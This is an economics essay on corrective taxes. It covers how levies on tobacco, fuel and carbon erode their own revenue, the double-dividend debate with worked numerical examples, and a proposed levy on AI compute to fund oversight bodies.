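# When a Corrective Tax Shrinks Its Own Revenue: Tobacco, Fuel and Carbon Taxes, and a Levy on AI Compute

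## How a corrective levy raises money, and why success reduces it

A corrective levy, or Pigouvian tax, is a tax on an activity that harms third parties, set high enough to make those who cause the harm pay for it. Governments tax tobacco, petrol and carbon emissions partly for this reason, and some lawmakers, researchers and company leaders now want to tax artificial intelligence as well. One option is a compute levy, a charge on the computing power that developers use to build or run AI systems. Its supporters hope that the revenue would pay public bodies to test, inspect and monitor AI developers, and that the charge would curb frontier training, the training of the most capable models, which uses the most compute. One levy may not be able to do both, because it raises no money from the compute it deters developers from using.

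In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) write that a tax on the AI sector would create "a steady source of revenue for AI regulatory capacity". For a corrective tax, however, they want a base that firms can still reduce, since otherwise the tax cannot change what firms do. They treat raising revenue and changing behaviour as separate objectives, each with its own suitable design, and that may well be right. But the two objectives conflict if a single levy has to serve both, because a base that firms can easily reduce is unlikely to be steady. Taxes on tobacco, fuel and carbon have the same problem.

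### A price on harm

The idea of a corrective levy goes back to Pigou, who in *The Economics of Welfare* (first edition 1920) compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two differ when selling a service to a customer also harms other people who have no practical way to claim compensation. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. A factory spoils a residential street, and motor cars wear out the roads. The sale of drink leaves the public to pay for extra policemen and prisons. In such cases the investor's return exceeds society's, so too much money flows into the business. Pigou argued that the state can close the gap with a tax, or with a bounty where the side effects are good.

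In one of Pigou's examples, Britain levied a petrol duty and a licence tax on motorists and spent the proceeds on the roads. Pigou thought this an incomplete application of the principle, but it has the advantage that fewer cars bring in less duty and also do less damage to the road surface. With other uses of the money, the need for spending does not always fall with the revenue.

Later economists defined the corrective rate precisely as the harm that one more unit of the activity does when the activity is at the level that is best for society. Keen's *Taxation and the environment* (2023) explains why this works. A firm that must pay 20 for each tonne it emits will cut every tonne that costs it less than 20 to avoid, and no others. If a further tonne also does 20 worth of harm, the firm stops cutting when another cut would cost more than the harm it prevents. The government does not need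 to know the firm's costs for this to work. It also does not need to consider how much money the levy will raise, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to rely on that money.

### Rate times base

The revenue from a levy is its rate multiplied by its base. The rate, *t*, is the charge per unit. The base, *B*, is the number of units on which people pay it, such as packs of cigarettes or tonnes of carbon dioxide. Since the base depends on the rate,

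*R* = *t* × *B*(*t*).

Suppose people would do 100 units of an activity if there were no levy, and each increase of 1 in the rate *t* removes one unit, so the base is *B* = 100 − *t*. The table below gives some values, and its last column shows the percentage by which the base shrinks when the rate rises by one per cent.

| Rate *t* | Base *B* | Revenue *R* | Response of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
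| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | – |

A public body that needs 1,600 a year can raise it with a rate of 20, which leaves 80 units of the harmful activity, or with a rate of 80, which leaves only 20 units. If the body needs 2,600 a year, no rate will raise enough.

A small increase in the rate raises more from each unit that remains but loses the whole of the old charge on each unit that disappears. In the example, raising the rate from 20 to 21 gains 79 on the 79 remaining units and loses 20 on the one that disappears. Raising it from 80 to 81 gains 19 and loses 80. Revenue peaks where the gain and the loss balance, which happens when a one per cent rise in the rate shrinks the base by one per cent. In the example, this revenue-maximising rate is 50.

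Published estimates rarely measure the response to the tax itself. They measure the response to the price, and this is the price elasticity: the percentage change in the quantity when the price rises by one per cent. The number is negative, and what matters here is its size, ε. Suppose a unit costs *c* before tax and sellers pass the levy on in full, so that buyers pay *c* + *t*. A one per cent rise in the tax then raises the price by only *t*/(*c* + *t*) per cent, because tax is only that share of the price. The base shrinks by ε times as much. Revenue therefore peaks where

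ε × *t*/(*c* + *t*) = 1.

In the worked example, *c* is 50. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 50, where the price is 100, tax makes up half of it, and the elasticity is 2. Revenue still rises as the rate goes from 25 to 50, even though demand is elastic (ε exceeds 1) at any rate above 25.

A price rise due to tax lowers tax revenue when the elasticity exceeds a threshold that depends on tax's share of the price. Where tax is 80 per cent of the price, the threshold is 1.25. In *Are Tobacco Taxes Still a Reliable Source of Revenue?*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, Hoffer puts the threshold at 1. That is correct for buyers' total spending, which sellers and the government share, but it holds for the government's part alone only if tax makes up virtually the whole price.

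*Tobacco Taxes & Government Revenues*, a 2018 Tobacconomics policy brief by the economist Evan Blecher, states the rule correctly but includes a number that can mislead. The brief takes a price of $1.00 of which 37 cents is tax, the worldwide median share for cigarettes in 2016, and doubles the tax. With an elasticity of 0.6, sales fall from 1,000 to 778 and revenue rises from $370 to about $576. The brief says revenue would still rise at any elasticity up to 1.35, but that threshold is for a doubling of the tax. Doubling raises the price by 37 per cent, and revenue is unchanged if sales halve, so the threshold is 50/37, or about 1.35. For a small increase from the same starting point, it is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. A large tax increase can therefore reduce revenue at elasticities where a small one would still raise it.

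Under the formula, if the elasticity is the same at every price and no greater than 1, its product with the tax share always stays below 1. Revenue then never peaks, and a government could always collect more by raising the rate. Jackson and Saba (1997), in *Some limits on taxing sin*, argue that this absurd result discredits the assumption of constant elasticity. They are surely right, because an elasticity estimated over small price changes is a poor guide to large ones. Their case was a 1993 proposal to raise the American federal cigarette tax from $0.24 to $2.24 a pack to help pay for health care. Forecasters who assumed a constant elasticity expected between $18 billion and $28 billion a year. Jackson and Saba instead estimated a demand curve with a choke price, at which the buyer stops buying altogether. On their estimates, the increase would have priced the representative smoker out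 of the market in thirteen states, and federal cigarette revenue would have fallen below 80 per cent of its existing level. They put the revenue peak at a tax of about $1.10 a pack. The representative smoker is a simplification, and real sales would fall gradually rather than stop at one price. But the gap between the forecasts came largely from the assumed shape of the demand curve at prices that nobody had yet observed.

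So far we have assumed that sellers raise the price by exactly the amount of the tax, but they may raise it by more. Dutkowsky and Sullivan (2014), in *Excise Taxes, Consumer Demand, Over-Shifting, and Tax Revenue*, model shops with some market power, each facing a constant elasticity of demand. If that elasticity is 2, an extra dollar of tax adds two dollars to the price, and revenue peaks when tax makes up a quarter of the price. With one-for-one pass-through, it would peak when tax makes up half. The more sellers add beyond the tax, the less the government can collect before buyers leave. That general result is sound, but the specific ratios deserve more caution because they rely on the elasticity of demand at a single shop. Customers can avoid one shop's price increase by going next door, but they would face a uniform tax there too.

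### Which side of the peak

In theory, the corrective rate can be higher than the rate that raises the most revenue. Nordhaus (2021), in *Green Taxes*, a chapter of *The Spirit of Green*, calls the hump-shaped relation between rate and revenue the pollution Laffer curve, after the economist Arthur Laffer, who argued that income tax rates could be so high that raising them further would not bring in more money. A rate beyond the peak is a mistake for an ordinary tax, since it does more damage to the economy and collects less, but it can be right for a corrective tax. Nordhaus imagines a carbon tax of $500 a tonne that ends emissions entirely. Such a tax would raise no revenue, but it would be the best one if ending emissions were the right goal.

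In the worked example, suppose each unit does 80 worth of harm. The corrective rate is then 80, which raises 1,600. A government could raise more money, 2,500, by cutting the rate to 50. People would then do thirty more units of the activity, each worth between 50 and 80 to them and doing 80 worth of harm to everybody else. Society would suffer a net loss of 450, before counting any good the extra 900 of public money might do. How to count that good is part of the debate over the double dividend.

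If each unit did only 20 worth of harm, the corrective rate would be 20, and the revenue would again be 1,600. Taxes on a severe harm and a mild one can therefore raise the same revenue, so revenue is a poor guide to how severe the harm is.

Nordhaus's figures for an American carbon tax show how much a forecast can overstate revenue by treating the tax base as fixed. If emissions stayed at 6 billion tonnes a year, a tax of $40 a tonne would raise $240 billion. But the tax would cut emissions by about a quarter, so it would raise $180 billion. At $100 a tonne it would raise about $400 billion, and revenue would peak at about $500 billion. On these estimates, raising the tax would increase revenue over most of the range of rates, and a finance ministry might not notice for many years that a high enough rate would reduce it.

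### Why revenue falls

Revenue from a corrective levy may fall because the levy has led people to do less of the harmful activity, as intended. But people may also have moved the activity beyond the levy's reach or cut back for unrelated reasons, or the rate may have lost value. Economists call the first three cases base erosion, though only the first is a clear success for the levy.

People can escape a corrective tax in several ways. Raising tobacco duty does not raise the price of smuggled cigarettes, as Tobacco in Australia's *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* points out, so each increase widens the gap between legal and illegal prices. Motorists near a border can fill up on the other side. According to the OECD's *Tax Revenue Implications of Decarbonising Road Transport* (2019), roughly 9 per cent of the Republic of Ireland's revenue from road fuel duties may come from such fuel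 tourism, because governments tax fuel where drivers buy it, not where they burn it. Ireland gains the revenue its neighbour loses, but the air is no cleaner. Developers might likewise respond to a tax on data centres by moving their computing abroad, a risk that Faivre and Cen acknowledge. Switching to an untaxed substitute also shrinks the tax base, but it reduces harm if a smoker changes to a much less harmful nicotine product rather than to untaxed cigarettes.

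Revenue figures don't show whether taxed sales fell because people smoked less or because they switched to smuggled cigarettes. A Tobacconomics brief reports that in Brazil, between 2010 and 2014, the real excise on a pack rose by 61 per cent and real revenue by 20 per cent, even though illicit cigarettes made up about a third of the market in 2013 (a quarter on another estimate). The brief presents this as evidence that tax increases raise revenue even where smuggling is common, and that is correct for Brazil in those years. But because revenue is the excise per pack multiplied by the number of taxed packs, taxed sales must have fallen by about a quarter (1.20 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.75). It would take a survey of smokers to find out how much of that fall was due to less smoking and how much to smuggling.

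The third cause is the background trend, the fall in consumption that would have happened without the tax. More efficient engines burn less fuel over the same distance, and some people give up smoking because their friends have. This trend is hard to separate from the effect of the tax, since a high fuel duty is itself a reason to buy an efficient car. But a government that attributes the whole decline to its levy will overestimate how much the next increase will reduce consumption.

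A tax set as a fixed sum per unit loses real value every year with inflation, unless the law raises it in step with prices. Keen argues that corrective taxes should generally take this form rather than a percentage of the price, because the harm depends on the number of tonnes or packs, not on what they cost. Australia, Chile, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden are among the countries that index their fuel taxes to inflation. Others do not, and the OECD cites research that found substantial losses in Germany. In South Africa, the real excise on a pack of cigarettes fell during the 1970s and 1980s, and real revenue fell sharply with it.

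In the worked example, inflation of 3 per cent a year reduces the real value of an unadjusted rate of 20 to about 15 after ten years. Real revenue falls from 1,600 to about 1,270, even though the base grows. An unadjusted rate of 80 falls to about 60 in real terms over the same period, but real revenue rises to about 2,410 and the harmful activity doubles. Failing to adjust a rate below the revenue peak loses money, so someone would probably notice eventually. When the rate is above the peak, the same failure raises revenue, and only the people who suffer the harm are likely to complain.

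All of these causes can operate at once. Environmental taxes brought in 6.3 per cent of tax and social contribution revenue in the European Union in 2010 and 5.2 per cent in 2024, according to the European Environment Agency, and the share fell in 25 of the 27 member states. The agency attributes the decline to electrification and other changes that shrank the base, decades without indexation in some countries, and energy tax relief that governments granted after prices jumped in 2021. A share can also fall because other taxes grew faster. The drop from 6.3 to 5.2 per cent is therefore not, on its own, a measure of environmental progress or failure.

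### Slow responses and growing bases

People take time to adjust to a price rise. When fuel prices go up, a commuter can drive a little less this month, but will not switch to a more efficient car until the old one wears out, and may not move closer to work for years. The OECD reports that a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices typically reduces petrol consumption by 2 to 3 per cent in the short run, and by more in the long run. A year or two of data therefore makes fuel duty look like a more reliable source of revenue than it is.

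The worked example shows how far first-year revenue can exceed what the levy raises in the long run. Suppose the rate rises from 20 to 80, and only a quarter of the eventual response comes in the first year. The base, which will eventually fall from 80 to 20, has so far fallen only to 65. First-year revenue is 80 × 65, or 5,200, which is more than three times the old figure and more than double the most that any rate can raise once people have adjusted. Revenue then falls back to 1,600. A budget of 2,600 would have looked safe in the first year, even though the levy can never sustain it. Legislators who base a spending commitment on the first year's receipts are likely to regret it.

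Estimates of long-run elasticity are less reliable than they look because they describe the past. The OECD warns that they are of limited use when technology is changing what people can switch to. For cigarettes, Hoffer gives two reasons to expect elasticity to rise: a given fall in sales is a larger percentage of a smaller market, and new substitutes such as vaping products and nicotine pouches make it easier to quit smoking. In a study Hoffer cites, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the elasticity for the United Kingdom at 1.01 using more than twenty years of data and at 2.61 using only the latest few years, compared with the 0.4 that policymakers usually apply to rich countries.

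Those recent estimates are very high, but a study that counts only taxed sales can't distinguish a smoker who turns to smuggled cigarettes from one who quits. That hardly matters for predicting revenue, but it matters a great deal for judging the effect on health. Revenue forecasts depend heavily on the elasticity used. The European Union, assuming an elasticity of 0.54, expects a proposed increase in its minimum cigarette taxes to raise an extra €13.7 billion, while Hoffer calculates a loss of €8 billion if the true figure is 1.5.

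Growth in demand can hide this effect. Suppose demand for the activity doubles, so that *B* = 2 × (100 − *t*), while the government raises the rate from 50 to 80. The base falls from 50 to 40, and revenue rises from 2,500 to 3,200. The increase comes entirely from the growth in demand, because the old rate of 50 would now have raised 5,000. The higher rate has cost the government 1,800, but the loss is hidden because total revenue never fell. The erosion shows up in the accounts only when demand stops growing.

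If the government had kept the rate at 50, however, the record revenue of 5,000 would have come with twice as much harm as before. Something like this happens with tobacco in countries where incomes are rising. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, noted that the number of smokers was still increasing in places such as Indonesia as cigarettes became more affordable. An International Monetary Fund guide, which the Bangladesh Network for Tobacco Tax Policy has republished as *How to Design and Enforce Tobacco Excises?*, linked Indonesia's high tobacco revenue more to the prevalence of smoking than to high tax rates. Revenue from a levy on any fast-growing activity can be misread in the same way, and computing for AI is growing very fast.

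### Whether lost revenue is only a sign of success

Some writers see no problem with a corrective tax that reduces its own revenue. Tax Research UK's *There's nothing wrong with a tax that raises no money* (2015) argues that if tobacco taxes worked as well as one could wish, nobody would smoke and the taxes would collect nothing. On this view, the purpose of the tax is to end the harm and the revenue is only a by-product, so there is no reason to regret losing it. This view has considerable merit because it follows directly from Pigou's reasoning, in which the money plays no part. Nordhaus's carbon tax that raises nothing reflects the same idea.

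Supporters of this argument tend to leave out its converse, which is that a levy may be correcting nothing if its revenue holds steady with no growth to mask a response. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that most taxes on vices raise revenue but do not change behaviour. That claim is too strong for tobacco, since even an elasticity of 0.4 means that a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by 4 per cent.

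But to call lost revenue a mere sign of success, one has to assume that nobody needed the money, or that the need for it shrinks along with the harm. Where a levy pays only for repairing the damage that the activity does, the second assumption can hold. Keen shows what it takes. Let *D*(*e*, *K*) be the damage from *e* units of the activity when the government buys *K* units of clean-up at a price *p*. The corrective rate is the extra damage from one more unit of the activity, *D*ₑ. The government should buy clean-up until the price of one more unit equals the damage that it prevents, so that *p* = −*D*ₖ. Revenue minus spending is then

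*e* × *D*ₑ + *K* × *D*ₖ.

By Euler's theorem, the levy always raises exactly what the clean-up costs if scaling *e* and *K* up together leaves the damage unchanged. If doubling both makes the damage worse, as Keen thinks likely for household waste and its collection, the levy raises more than the clean-up costs. The two sums therefore need not match in general.

The picture changes when a large part of the spending is fixed. Suppose that an agency costs *F* a year however little of the activity there is, plus *v* for each unit that it has to deal with. The levy covers the cost only if

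(*t* − *v*) × *B*(*t*) ≥ *F*.

If *v* is 20 and *F* is 1,000 in the worked example, then at a rate of 80 the left-hand side is 60 × 20, or 1,200, and the agency can cover its costs. At a rate of 90 it is 70 × 10, or 700, and the agency runs short, even though it has half as many units to deal with. The variable cost doesn't cause the shortfall, because it falls in proportion to the base. A body that inspects AI developers would probably have a large *F*, since it needs its specialists and testing equipment whether the developers train twenty large models in a year or five.

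The first assumption, that nobody needed the money, fails whenever a government has come to use the levy for something unrelated to the harm. Hoffer calls the decline of smoking a tremendous win for public health, but notes that it leaves less money for the programmes that tobacco taxes support. Financial Advisor's *Why Taxing Bad Things Isn't Always Good Policy* argues that a government that draws much of its yearly revenue from carbon taxes would face a large deficit or severe spending cuts if emissions ceased, and might become wary of ending them. This is a plausible conjecture about how governments behave, and the incentive behind it is clear. To charge the corrective rate of 80, a government that had built its programmes on the 2,500 it collects at a rate of 50 would have to cut them by 900 or raise 900 from other taxes.

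## The double-dividend debate: can a corrective tax also be a good source of revenue?

If the government in the worked example cuts its rate from 80 to 50, society suffers a net loss of 450 and the treasury gains 900. Whether the cut is worth making depends on how much good the 900 can do. The government could use it to reduce other taxes, which also do damage. A tax on wages, for instance, leads some people to work less than they would if they kept all their pay. Economists call this damage the excess burden of a tax, because it comes on top of the money people hand over. Fullerton and Metcalf, in *Environmental Taxes and the Double-Dividend Hypothesis*, cite estimates that an extra dollar of income tax costs the private sector about $1.35, an excess burden of 35 cents. Cutting income tax by 900 would then spare people an excess burden of 315, which is less than the loss of 450.

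The result is different for an activity that does only 20 worth of harm per unit. Raising the rate from 20 to 30 brings in an extra 500, and an income tax cut of that size reduces excess burden by 175. People also give up ten units that were worth on average 5 more to them than the harm they did, a loss of 50. On these figures, which leave out the levy's effect on wages, the government ought to charge more than the corrective rate. Some economists drew the same conclusion about real taxes. Nearly all the evidence on how much the wage effect matters comes from economic models, and the answer depends a good deal on the modellers' assumptions.

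### Two dividends from one tax

Goulder (1995), in *Environmental Taxation and the Double Dividend*, traces the optimistic case to Gordon Tullock in 1967. In 1984 David Terkla made what appears to be the first numerical estimate of how much a country could gain by using pollution taxes to reduce other taxes. David Pearce, writing about carbon taxes in 1991, described the result as a double dividend: less pollution and a tax system that does less damage to the economy.

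Carbon taxes made the idea important because they could raise so much. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are All Market-Based Environmental Regulations Equal?* puts the yield of an American tax of $75 per ton of carbon at around $90 billion a year, about a sixth of what the federal government then collected in personal income tax. What the government did with such a sum seemed to change everything. Goulder reports a 1993 calculation by Nordhaus in which the best carbon tax started at about $5 a ton if the government returned the revenue in lump sums, and at $59 if it cut distorting taxes instead. (A lump-sum payment is the same whatever a person earns or buys, so it gives nobody a reason to behave differently.)

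A double dividend is possible in principle. *Green Taxes: Can We Protect the Environment and Improve the Tax System at the Same Time?* gives an example from the economist Agnar Sandmo in which pollution taxes set equal to the harm raise enough to fund the entire public budget, so the government can abolish every distorting tax. No actual government comes close to raising that much from pollution taxes, so the dispute is about what happens when pollution taxes and distorting taxes coexist.

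Much of the early confusion arose because people used the same phrase for different claims. Goulder separates them with the notion of gross cost, which is what a tax reform costs people when one leaves out any change in the environment. Write *C*(*t*, *x*) for the gross cost of introducing a corrective tax *t* and returning all the revenue by method *x*. The weak form of the double dividend is

*C*(*t*, cut in a distorting tax) < *C*(*t*, lump-sum payments).

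The strong form is

*C*(*t*, cut in a typical distorting tax) ≤ 0.

Goulder also defines an intermediate form, which requires only that the second inequality hold for at least one distorting tax, perhaps an unusually bad one.

The weak form is close to true by definition, since economists call a tax distorting when it does more damage than a lump-sum tax that raises the same amount. It is still useful for comparing a pollution tax with a fixed number of permits given free to existing firms. Fullerton, Leicester and Smith, in *Environmental Taxes*, point out that free permits raise consumer prices just as the tax does, but the firms keep the money. A government that gives permits away therefore forgoes revenue it could have used to cut other taxes.

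Only the strong form would make a corrective tax a good source of revenue in its own right. If it held, legislators could adopt a carbon tax without knowing how much harm carbon emissions do, as long as they do some. Goulder suspects that this explains much of the interest in the idea, because estimates of environmental benefits are so uncertain.

### How a corrective tax lowers wages

Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, examined the strong form in a simple model economy. All households are alike. Labour is the only input and can produce clean goods, dirty goods or public services at the same cost. The government taxes wages and dirty goods to fund a fixed amount of spending. Households choose how much to work and how to divide their spending between clean and dirty goods.

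Suppose a worker produces 1,000 a month, pays 300 in wage tax, and spends the remaining 700 on 140 units of dirty goods and 560 units of clean goods, each priced at 1. The government then adds a 50 per cent tax on dirty goods and cuts the wage tax by the amount the new tax raises.

| | Before | With the new tax, if purchases stay the same | With the new tax, after the worker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
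| Dirty goods bought | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| Clean goods bought | 560 | 560 | 600 |
| Revenue from dirty goods | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| Revenue from wages | 300 | 230 | 250 |
| Take-home pay | 700 | 770 | 750 |

If the worker's purchases stayed the same, the wage tax cut would exactly cover the higher price of dirty goods, and nobody would be better or worse off. But the tax is meant to change what people buy. When the worker switches 40 units of spending from dirty to clean goods, the new tax raises only 50. Take-home pay rises to 750, while the old basket of goods now costs 770. The worker ends up buying 100 dirty and 600 clean units. The worker could have afforded this basket before the reform but chose a different one, so apart from the cleaner air, a month's work now buys something the worker values less.

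Some people respond to lower real pay by working less. If this worker works 1 per cent less and cuts spending in proportion, revenue falls by 2.5 from the wage tax and by 0.5 from the tax on dirty goods. The government then has to raise the wage tax again to keep its spending at 300, which reduces take-home pay further. The corrective tax has therefore reduced its own base and then the much larger base of the wage tax.

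Bovenberg and de Mooij write the effect of a small change on welfare, in money terms, as

d*W* = τ*h* × d*L* + (*t* − *m*) × d*D*.

Here τ is the wage tax rate, *h* is what an hour of work produces, *L* is hours worked, *D* is the quantity of dirty goods, *t* is the tax on them and *m* is the harm that one more unit does. An extra hour of work produces *h*. The worker receives (1 − τ)*h* and values the lost hour of leisure at about that amount, so the rest, τ*h*, is a gain to society. With no wage tax, the first term is zero and the best policy is to set *t* equal to *m*, as Pigou's reasoning requires. If there is a wage tax and *t* already equals *m*, the second term is zero. A slightly lower tax on dirty goods would then raise employment and therefore welfare, so the best rate is below *m*.

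In their solution, the loss of employment from raising the tax on dirty goods is proportional to the tax already in place, so the first small increase from zero causes no loss and each further increase causes a larger one. But Goulder warns that a small corrective tax isn't always safe, because simulations of even a very small carbon tax gave large gross costs once the modellers included the actual flaws of the American tax system.

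In the basic model, no choice of tax cut can change the outcome, because a tax at the same rate on everything people buy is equivalent to a wage tax. A tax on dirty goods alone is in effect a wage tax with a narrow base. Using its revenue to cut the ordinary wage tax can at most undo the damage it did to wages, and the switch from preferred goods to less preferred ones is a further loss. That switch also cleans the air, but people enjoy cleaner air however little they work. The loss, by contrast, reduces the value of what they can buy with each hour of work.

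Goulder adapts two terms from the economist Ian Parry. The revenue-recycling effect is the gain from cutting other taxes, and the tax-interaction effect is the harm that higher prices do by making existing taxes more damaging. Nordhaus's figure of $59 included only the first effect, because the model contained no existing taxes. Goulder thinks that including them would probably have reversed the result.

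Parry (1995), in *Pollution Taxes and Revenue Recycling*, reached much the same conclusion as Bovenberg and de Mooij in a different way. For taxes on consumer goods, the two effects together reduce welfare unless the taxed good is a relatively weak substitute for leisure. Parry estimated that the best pollution tax is between 63 and 78 per cent of the harm when all the revenue is used to cut other taxes.

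### Dividing the harm by the cost of public money

The marginal cost of public funds, μ, is what society gives up when the government raises one more unit of revenue. McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, explains it as one plus the excess burden of the last dollar raised. If μ is 1.3, the private sector loses $130 worth of benefits so that the government can spend another $100. The rule for the best corrective tax, which McKitrick credits to a 1975 paper by Sandmo, is then

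*t** = *m* ÷ μ.

In an example from *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015), a tonne of carbon dioxide does $33 worth of harm and μ is 1.3, so the best tax is about $25 a tonne. Parry's range of 63 to 78 per cent corresponds to a μ between about 1.3 and 1.6.

A government short of money should charge polluters less, odd as that seems. Clean air is a public good, like a park or a police force, and people pay for it through lower real wages. When existing taxes already do a lot of damage, every public good becomes more expensive, so the government should buy less of each. De Mooij and Bovenberg (1994) concluded that high estimates of this damage weaken the case for environmental taxes, although many people had assumed that they strengthened it.

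In the earlier worked example, the rule with a μ of 1.3 lowers a corrective rate of 20 to about 15.4, and revenue falls from 1,600 to about 1,300. The simple calculation at the start of this section implied raising the rate to 30. For the severe harm, the rule lowers the rate from 80 to about 61.5, and revenue rises from 1,600 to nearly 2,400 because 80 was beyond the revenue peak. The adjustment can raise or lower revenue, so it is a mistake to treat the rule as a way to collect more.

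The rule also implies that countries should tax the same harm at different rates. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but McKitrick notes that the marginal cost of public funds varies between tax systems and that the best carbon price should vary with it. Officials seldom make this adjustment. According to McKitrick, the US government group that estimated the social cost of carbon in 2013 did not mention it.

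Some of the argument over whether the best tax is above or below the harm depends on which taxes are counted. Fullerton (1996), in *Second-Best Pollution Taxes*, observes that a wage tax already falls on dirty goods, since it is equivalent to a uniform tax on all goods. A wage tax of 20 per cent leaves a worker with 80 out of every 100 earned, which has the same effect as adding 25 per cent to every price. If the government also charges 20 per cent on dirty goods, their total tax is equivalent to 50 per cent (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5). If the harm is 26 per cent of the price, the separate pollution tax is below the harm, while the total tax on dirty goods is well above it. The rule that sets the tax below the harm applies to the extra tax on dirty goods, over and above the tax on everything else.

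Metcalf (2000), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation: Pigou, Taxation, and Pollution*, goes further and argues that the emphasis on tax rates is misguided. The argument has some merit, because a heavy wage tax makes people work less and consume less, including fewer dirty goods, so a country could have little pollution even with a low pollution tax. But a government setting a pollution tax still needs to know what rate to charge.

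### Where the basic result fails

The result that the best rate lies below the harm depends on people working more when their pay rises. If they worked less, because higher pay let them take more time off, the strong double dividend would appear. Bovenberg and de Mooij cite evidence that people usually work more. They also assume that clean and dirty goods are equally good substitutes for leisure. Jacobs and de Mooij mention a 2007 study by West and Williams that found otherwise for petrol, which people tend to use in their free time. A petrol tax therefore raises the cost of leisure as well as driving, which partly offsets the wage tax's discouragement of work and could justify a rate above the harm.

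Other exceptions come from the existing tax system. Economists call the income from owning something in fixed supply, such as land or an oil deposit, a rent. Taxing rent does no economic damage, because the tax doesn't reduce the supply. If a pollution tax falls mostly on previously untaxed rents, it can fund a cut in wage taxes while doing very little economic damage. Goulder describes a model by Bovenberg and van der Ploeg in which this happens and both employment and welfare rise, provided that the fixed asset accounts for a large share of production and firms can easily replace natural resources with labour. Carbon taxes are less promising than they look, because governments charge them on the quantity of fuel rather than the rent from owning it.

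A tax system may also rely too heavily on one source of revenue. Most of the American studies that Goulder reviews found that taxes on capital do more damage per dollar than taxes on labour. Consumers pay a petrol tax largely out of their wages, so using the revenue to cut taxes on capital would shift the burden towards labour, where it does less damage. Taxing the fossil fuels that firms burn is less likely to have this effect. Making machinery takes a lot of energy, so the tax reduces the return on investment and falls on capital.

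The case is simpler where a government subsidises fuel, because a carbon tax then cancels part of the subsidy and removes a distortion instead of adding one. A large country that imports its oil can also gain at the expense of foreign producers, who bear part of an oil tax because it lowers the world price.

Some environmental taxes may also be harder to evade than the taxes they replace, an argument that Jacobs and de Mooij cite from Liu (2013). People who work for undeclared cash pay no income tax on it, but they pay fuel tax whenever they buy petrol. Shifting from income tax to fuel tax would therefore tax some of that cash indirectly. The advantage should be largest in countries with a lot of undeclared work, and small where employers deduct income tax before paying wages.

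Goulder objects that, apart from the gain at foreigners' expense, the strong dividend depends on a tax system that was already badly designed. If capital taxes are too high, the government could lower them and raise wage taxes without any pollution tax, which is a good reason not to credit the pollution tax with the whole gain. The objection is weaker as political advice, because a legislature that has refused to reform capital taxes for decades might agree to do it as part of a package. Goulder concedes the possibility but is uneasy about a strategy that relies on voters not noticing who really pays.

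### When the income tax also redistributes

The models of the early 1990s included a wage tax but assumed that all households were alike. A government would not need a wage tax in that case, because it could charge everyone the same lump sum, which distorts nothing. Real governments avoid lump-sum taxes because the poor could not afford them, but that reason doesn't apply in a model where everyone earns the same.

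Jacobs and de Mooij (a co-author of the 1994 result) rebuilt the analysis with workers who differ in earning power. In their model, the government can tax wages and can pay or charge everyone the same lump sum. A higher wage tax discourages work, but it also moves money from richer people to poorer ones. A government that values equality should raise the wage tax until the harm from a small further increase would equal the benefit of the extra redistribution.

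At that point, raising another 100 through the wage tax may cost 130, but it also brings redistribution worth 30. The government could instead raise the 100 by reducing the equal payment to everyone, which costs 100. The two methods cost the same on balance, so μ equals one and the corrective rate, which is the harm divided by μ, needs no discount. The weak double dividend also disappears, because using the revenue to cut wage taxes is no better than paying it out in equal sums.

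Jacobs and de Mooij find that when the wage tax is not set at its best level, μ is above one if the government redistributes too much and below one if it redistributes too little. The best pollution tax may therefore be lower or higher than the harm. Their model includes the 1994 result as the special case in which redistribution has no value.

Whether to apply the discount therefore depends partly on a value judgement. Two economists who agree on how people respond to taxes may still disagree about μ because one of them cares more about inequality, so it is hard to defend a figure such as 1.3 as a fact about an economy. Still, the reply is not a general reason to charge more than the harm to raise money.

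Later work has added qualifications. In simulations by Jacobs and a colleague, the best tax equalled the harm under one standard description of how households divide their spending, but not under another. *Second-Best Pigouvian Taxation* questions whether anyone can isolate a purely environmental part of a tax, because work, consumption and environmental quality all affect one another.

### What the simulations found

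In theory, the strong form is possible but unlikely, so judging it requires models with realistic figures. Goulder's survey compares 11 simulations from five models. Most of the simulations are of a carbon tax whose revenue is used to cut personal income tax. Welfare, excluding environmental benefits, fell in nine and rose in two.

| Model | Countries | Simulations | Welfare fell | Welfare rose |
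|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRI | United States | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goulder | United States | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Jorgenson–Wilcoxen | United States | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LINK | United States | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shah–Larsen | United States, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In Goulder's own model, a carbon tax of $25 a ton cost 33 cents in welfare for each dollar it raised, even after the income tax cut. A tax on the energy content of fossil fuels cost 28 cents.

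The count of nine losses to two gains overstates the agreement, because five of the losses come from a single model that covers only part of the economy. Both gains come from the Jorgenson–Wilcoxen model, so four models show losses and one shows gains. Savings respond more strongly to returns in that model than in Goulder's, and capital moves freely between industries. Taxes on capital therefore do more damage there and cutting them brings a larger benefit, which helps to explain one of the two gains. Goulder found it harder to explain the other, in which the revenue went to cut taxes on labour.

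These models date from the early 1990s and test the strong form. The weak form has fared better. Marron and Morris (2016), in *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?*, report that in most modelling studies of a carbon tax, using the revenue to cut distorting taxes costs the economy significantly less than paying it out in lump sums. The tax cuts could offset some, perhaps all, of the carbon tax's drag on the economy. Bovenberg and Goulder, in *Optimal Environmental Taxation in the Presence of Other Taxes*, found with both algebra and simulation that the best tax rate is generally below the harm from each unit of pollution.

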